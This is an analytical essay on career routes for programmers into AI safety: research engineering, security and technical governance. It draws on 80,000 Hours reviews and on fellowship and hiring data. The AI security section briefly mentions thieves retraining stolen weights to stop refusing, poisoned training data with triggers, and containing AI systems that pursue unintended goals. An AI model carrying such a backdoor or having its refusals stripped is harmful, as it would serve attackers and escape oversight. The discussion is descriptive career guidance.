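Whether to learn to code is now "much more ambiguous", according to the 2026 guide, though it does not advise against learning. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* lists coding among the skills whose future is "a lot more uncertain", but includes machine learning and security among the fields worth knowing. AI is automating coding while increasing the need for people who can direct and check the systems that do it.

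The guide names four categories of skill that AI is likely to make more valuable: skills that are hard to automate, skills that people need in order to develop or deploy AI, skills that produce things people could use far more of, and skills that are hard for others to learn. 80,000 Hours advises choosing a skill that is valuable today and fits at least two of them. Three kinds of software work fit roughly as follows:

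| | Routine junior coding | ML engineering | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to automate | No | Partly | Partly |
| Needed for AI | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| People want far more of the output | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Hard for others to learn | No | Yes | Yes |

Routine coding does badly on the first category because a computer can run and check code at once, which makes coding ideal for training AI by trial and error. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI is automating much of ML engineering too, but argues that the work left to humans is becoming more valuable, because a 1% gain in efficiency is worth more as AI spreads. It cites rapidly rising salaries as evidence. Finding a known type of security flaw is fairly easy to automate, but defending an organisation against an opponent who adapts is harder, and someone still has to take responsibility for the decisions.

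The fourth category conflicts with one of the profile's main selling points, that people can become employable programmers in less than a year, because their competitors can do the same. The guide also favours skills that are fast to learn, so a learner has to compromise, perhaps by learning basic coding quickly and then specialising.

### When partial automation helps

In response to pessimists, the guide argues that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. When cash machines arrived, the number of clerks in a US bank branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. It fell once customers could bank online.

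A calculation shows when the same could happen in software. Suppose writing code takes 60% of an engineer's time and AI does that part for free. Each feature then takes 40% as long, so an engineer produces a = 2.5 times as many. If prices fall in line with costs and the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy a^ε times as many features, and firms need a^(ε − 1) times as many engineers. That is 58% more engineers if ε is 1.5, and 37% fewer if ε is 0.5. The reply therefore holds only if customers want a lot more software as it gets cheaper. It fails if AI can do the whole job, because no human part is left to become more valuable.

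80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with a model by the research group Epoch AI. If AI becomes able to do every economically important task in the early 2030s, average wages in the model rise tenfold by about 2037 and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising. In late 2026, AI could not yet fully automate Epoch AI's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from that work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

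The guide goes too far, though, when it concludes that automation lowers wages only when it is nearly complete. That may be true of the average wage, but the guide's own taxi example shows that it isn't true of every occupation. Ride-sharing apps tripled the number of drivers and cut their pay by about 20%, even though people still did all the driving. The apps made the job easier to enter, and AI could do the same to programming.

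In software, the work left to people seems to be checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry over into more software or more jobs. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Todd likewise thinks engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever, according to Qureshi's summary of their interview.

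This helps people who can already review code. For example, if AI could do half of a senior engineer's work but nearly all of a beginner's, it could make the senior more valuable and remove the beginner's job. Reviewing also depends on debugging, the skill on which AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind.

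## Three routes into AI safety work

Two of the uses in Hilton's profile, research engineering and information security, lead straight into AI safety. Technical governance is a third route, which 80,000 Hours recommends in a separate review. Programming skill helps in all three, but each also requires something a programming course doesn't teach.

### Research engineering

80,000 Hours distinguishes two jobs in empirical safety research, which means running experiments on existing AI systems. A research lead proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction. A research engineer, whom 80,000 Hours also calls a research contributor, builds and runs the experiments. Leads need research taste, or good judgement about which questions to pursue. The vast majority have a PhD, which takes four to six years, but some engineers become leads without one. Engineers need to be very good programmers.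 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably have more impact in general, but a person's fit for the role matters more than which of the two they choose.

Suppose a lead has a safety test that works on 1,000 examples and wants to run it on a million. The engineer spreads the work over many machines, sets failed runs to restart overnight and builds a display that shows which examples went wrong. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, suggests, for example, that engineers raise the use of a team's AI chips from 30% to 90% of capacity, which would let the team run three times as many experiments on the same hardware. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2022 that a single experiment on a very large model could cost millions of dollars, so even a 10% saving might cover an engineer's salary.

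80,000 Hours says a strong software engineer can apply for these jobs "right now", even without a background in machine learning, although having one helps. In its 2022 review of software engineering, it calls the need for such a background a myth. The engineers it consulted suggested learning about distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), numerical computing or security instead.

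Yet 80,000 Hours also warns, in the same review of safety research, that a shortage of managers makes jobs difficult to get. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the shortage. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with money to spend turn away promising people and hire those who need little supervision. To find them, employers rely mostly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trust.

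Teichman also found that putting safety features into commercial AI models is a separate job from safety research. The job takes senior engineering skills, and AI companies often fill it from their existing staff.

The shortage of managers weakens the premise that engineers are a bottleneck. If a lead can supervise four engineers and already has four, a better applicant can only replace one of them. The team then gains only the difference between the two engineers' work, which may be much less than one engineer's work. An engineer who can also manage researchers would add more. Research management seems to be "a substantial bottleneck", according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

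Beginners have few jobs to apply for. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had senior titles and only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Organisations also fill many posts without advertising, but that mostly helps people who already have contacts.

### Fellowships and courses

Newcomers often enter AI safety through a fellowship, where they do a few months of supervised research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, and that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

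MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest programme so far. It received 2,210 completed applications, up from 878 three cohorts earlier, and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants.

For experimental research, MATS based half of an applicant's initial score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Software engineering made up 30% of the technical part, or about a tenth of the total. MATS also marked down research experience in distant fields by 40%. An excellent programmer who has never done research would therefore start well behind a machine learning PhD student. But some mentors give software engineering more weight than this formula does, and MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience in its call for winter 2027.

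In MATS's (2026) analysis of its own selection, an admitted applicant had outscored a rejected one on a standard coding test in 70% to 78% of random pairings. Among fellows, however, the score had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Coding skill may still matter, because selection had already removed many of the weaker coders and the remaining differences may have been too small to affect the ratings. Everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work.

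ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning engineering for safety research. In summer 2026, 571 people applied and 26 finished. ARENA gives two figures for the number of people it selected, 30 and 35, so its acceptance rate was 5% or 6%. Only four of the 26 had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year, while twelve had or were pursuing a doctorate. In the previous cohort, seven of 29 had that much engineering experience.

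The participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, so the course saved them about a month. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. The participants' average rating of their own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 on a ten-point scale.

ARENA's job outcomes are harder to interpret. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending the course.

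MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it selects people who are already good at research and want to work in the field, and many would have found such jobs anyway. In its 2025 alumni survey, 32 of 123 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with professional connections. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative.

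### Whether to work for an AI company

Many safety jobs are at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models. Engineers there may speed up the development they are worried about. Arden Koehler sets out 80,000 Hours' position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) and accepts that the vast majority of roles at these companies, including those outside research and engineering, probably accelerate AI progress.

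*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and treats work at these companies as irresponsible. It argues that no company has a workable way to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. Contracts may also stop employees from taking an important safety insight elsewhere.

Koehler replies that "it's complicated" and depends on the role and the company. 80,000 Hours still suggests some of these jobs because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside the companies. In 2022 it reported that the experts it consulted expected most non-safety projects to be harmless. It revised its advice in 2024, partly because events over the previous year had made it more concerned.

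The reply is fairly convincing for someone who joins a safety team whose work the company will use. It is less convincing for an engineer who takes a general job at the company as training, which 80,000 Hours partly encourages by calling leading AI companies probably the best places to become a good machine learning engineer. Someone who triples the use of a safety team's chips could do the same for the team training the next model. They might say that the company would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, but that would mean they also make little difference by joining its safety team. Engineers who find the objection persuasive can do similar work at METR, the nonprofit Redwood Research or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

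### AI security

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Ordinary customers use a model through its developer, which can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. A thief can run the model privately, train it to stop refusing requests and pass on copies that the developer can't recall. The theft may need little equipment, because a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

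*AI security*, 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, gives two examples of how model weights could leak. An employee could copy files to a personal account, or an attacker could infer secrets from the physical behaviour of the chips. The review also uses Anthropic's Mythos model to show how much a theft could matter. In April 2026, Anthropic held the model back after finding that it could discover vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and gave a few partners access so that they could repair the flaws first. A thief with the weights could have begun attacking before the repairs were finished.

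Security specialists also look for poisoned training data, which can make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They design ways to check whether countries are keeping to agreements on AI, and some build safeguards to contain AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

Hilton's profile points beginners to a computing degree or Google's online certificate, but the 2026 review is mainly for people who already work in security. 80,000 Hours reasons that security professionals can learn the necessary AI on their own or on the job, whereas an AI specialist would need much longer to learn to think like an attacker. It tells experienced people to start applying now. For people early in their careers, it suggests quickly becoming expert in one narrow area, such as a method of hardware verification, or joining a fellowship or a leading research group.

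This is a clear change from Jarrah Bloomfield's earlier 80,000 Hours review of information security, which explained how to enter the profession from scratch, through a degree or a job in IT support, and how a certificate could help. Bloomfield advised newcomers to spend their first few years somewhere with good security practices, because small organisations working on important problems often can't train them. That still seems the most realistic path for a beginner, but it leads first to an ordinary security job, and to AI security only some years later. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that would help beginners get there sooner.

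A commenter on Bloomfield's review raised the good objection that organisations could presumably hire ordinary security professionals and tell them what to worry about. If so, someone who enters security to help with AI adds little. Someone replied describing a company that tried this. The company told its contractors that it cared more about its mission than money, but they still wrote policies designed to reassure customers, including the line "don't be the reason [company] loses a sale".

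The example shows that briefing professionals can fail, though it's only one anecdote. 80,000 Hours' newer argument strengthens the objection, because if security experts can learn about AI easily, employers have less reason to wait for people who care about AI to learn security. The best argument for entering the field is that there are too few experts of either kind, particularly in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, where 80,000 Hours thinks demand is greatest.

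### Technical governance

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips above a performance threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia was selling a new chip to Chinese customers within months. It used the same underlying design, with one specification changed just enough to put it under the threshold.

The rule failed because it had to define dangerous chips by measurements, and the manufacturer could change a measurement without making the chip much less useful. An engineer can anticipate this by asking which specifications limit AI training and which ones a manufacturer could lower with little loss of usefulness. For example, limiting the speed of each chip may achieve little if buyers can connect more of the slower ones. This difficulty remains even when politicians agree on closing loopholes. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22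 to close a different one, which let companies use restricted chips remotely through the cloud.

Technical governance also includes designing tests for dangerous capabilities, checking companies' safety claims and working out whether officials can enforce a proposed rule. Employers include think tanks, auditors such as METR, AI companies and governments. In the US government, the Bureau of Industry and Security handles the chip controls, and the standards agency NIST develops ways to evaluate AI systems.

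Applicants for policy roles need to be comfortable with numbers, understand how modern AI is built and be able to follow a research paper. Most roles also require some programming, but many need less technical depth than safety research, and even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be valuable in Washington. Being able to explain to a senator's assistant why model weights are hard to secure often matters more than further technical expertise. 80,000 Hours recommends policy fellowships and internships for entering the field, and says that one widely read analysis of a technical policy question can establish someone's credibility. Some US government jobs require citizenship and a security clearance.

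The pay is much lower than at AI companies, and the gap grows with seniority. Jobs that depend on government funding or political appointments are also less secure, and some people will dislike spending more time on memos and meetings than on building things.

The main reason for doubt is that programmers may lack the scarcer half of the skill set. 80,000 Hours writes that there are far more roles than qualified people, but gives no count of either. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, such as which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. He did fewer interviews on governance than on research, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expresses less certainty about governance than about any other part of the field. Somewhat reassuringly, the leaders surveyed for *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told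 Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) thought that one to three years of policy experience was plenty.

### What job postings can show

The best available count of the skills employers ask for covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it requires. The analysis counted how often each tag appeared, alone and with others, and compared types of employer.

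Research appeared in 43% of postings, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and information security in 19%. A posting could have several tags, so the shares overlap. Security was the most common requirement at AI companies, appearing in 49% of 645 postings, compared with 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. A third of postings at the UK AI Security Institute required software engineering, compared with only 12% at other public institutions.

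These figures show that employers want people with software and security skills, but not whether there is a shortage, because they don't measure how many good applicants each job attracts. A job that gets 300 suitable applications in a week counts as one posting, and so does a job that is still unfilled after a year of searching.

80,000 Hours lists jobs that it considers promising, so a high share of security jobs could partly reflect its own opinion that security matters. Using the job board to confirm that opinion would be circular. The count also misses jobs that employers fill privately. Some advertisements cover several vacancies, and others appear more than once.

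Barnes's survey measured shortages more directly. Employers found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. Programmers weren't on the list. With only 38 respondents, the survey can't rule out a shortage of engineers at particular organisations, and a general list could easily miss specialists in hardware security. But together with the crowded fellowships, the survey suggests that the shortage Hilton described is now mostly of experienced engineers, security specialists and managers.

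### Moving between the routes

Hilton's claim that a great programmer can move around most uses of the skill "relatively easily" is partly right for these three routes. Nearly half of the job postings that listed software engineering also listed research skills, and a third of the security postings listed software engineering. But someone who meets one of these requirements doesn't necessarily meet the other.

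For an engineer who has spent five years keeping a bank's payment system running, research engineering is probably the easiest move, because she already knows distributed systems and could learn the machine learning basics in a few months. She might start by fixing problems in the open-source tools that safety researchers use, so that people who could recommend her can see her work. Governance would use less of her engineering skill, and she would have to learn how officials make decisions. Security would be the hardest unless her job at the bank included defending the system against attackers.

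Moving into governance later is easier than moving out of it. 80,000 Hours notes that governance work often benefits from technical training and industry experience, so two years on a safety team would make the engineer a stronger candidate. A security specialist could use much of the same expertise to advise on how to verify an AI treaty. But someone who has spent three years writing policy memos may have no recent code to show a research team. People also move between companies and government. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, though her case is weak evidence about junior programmers.
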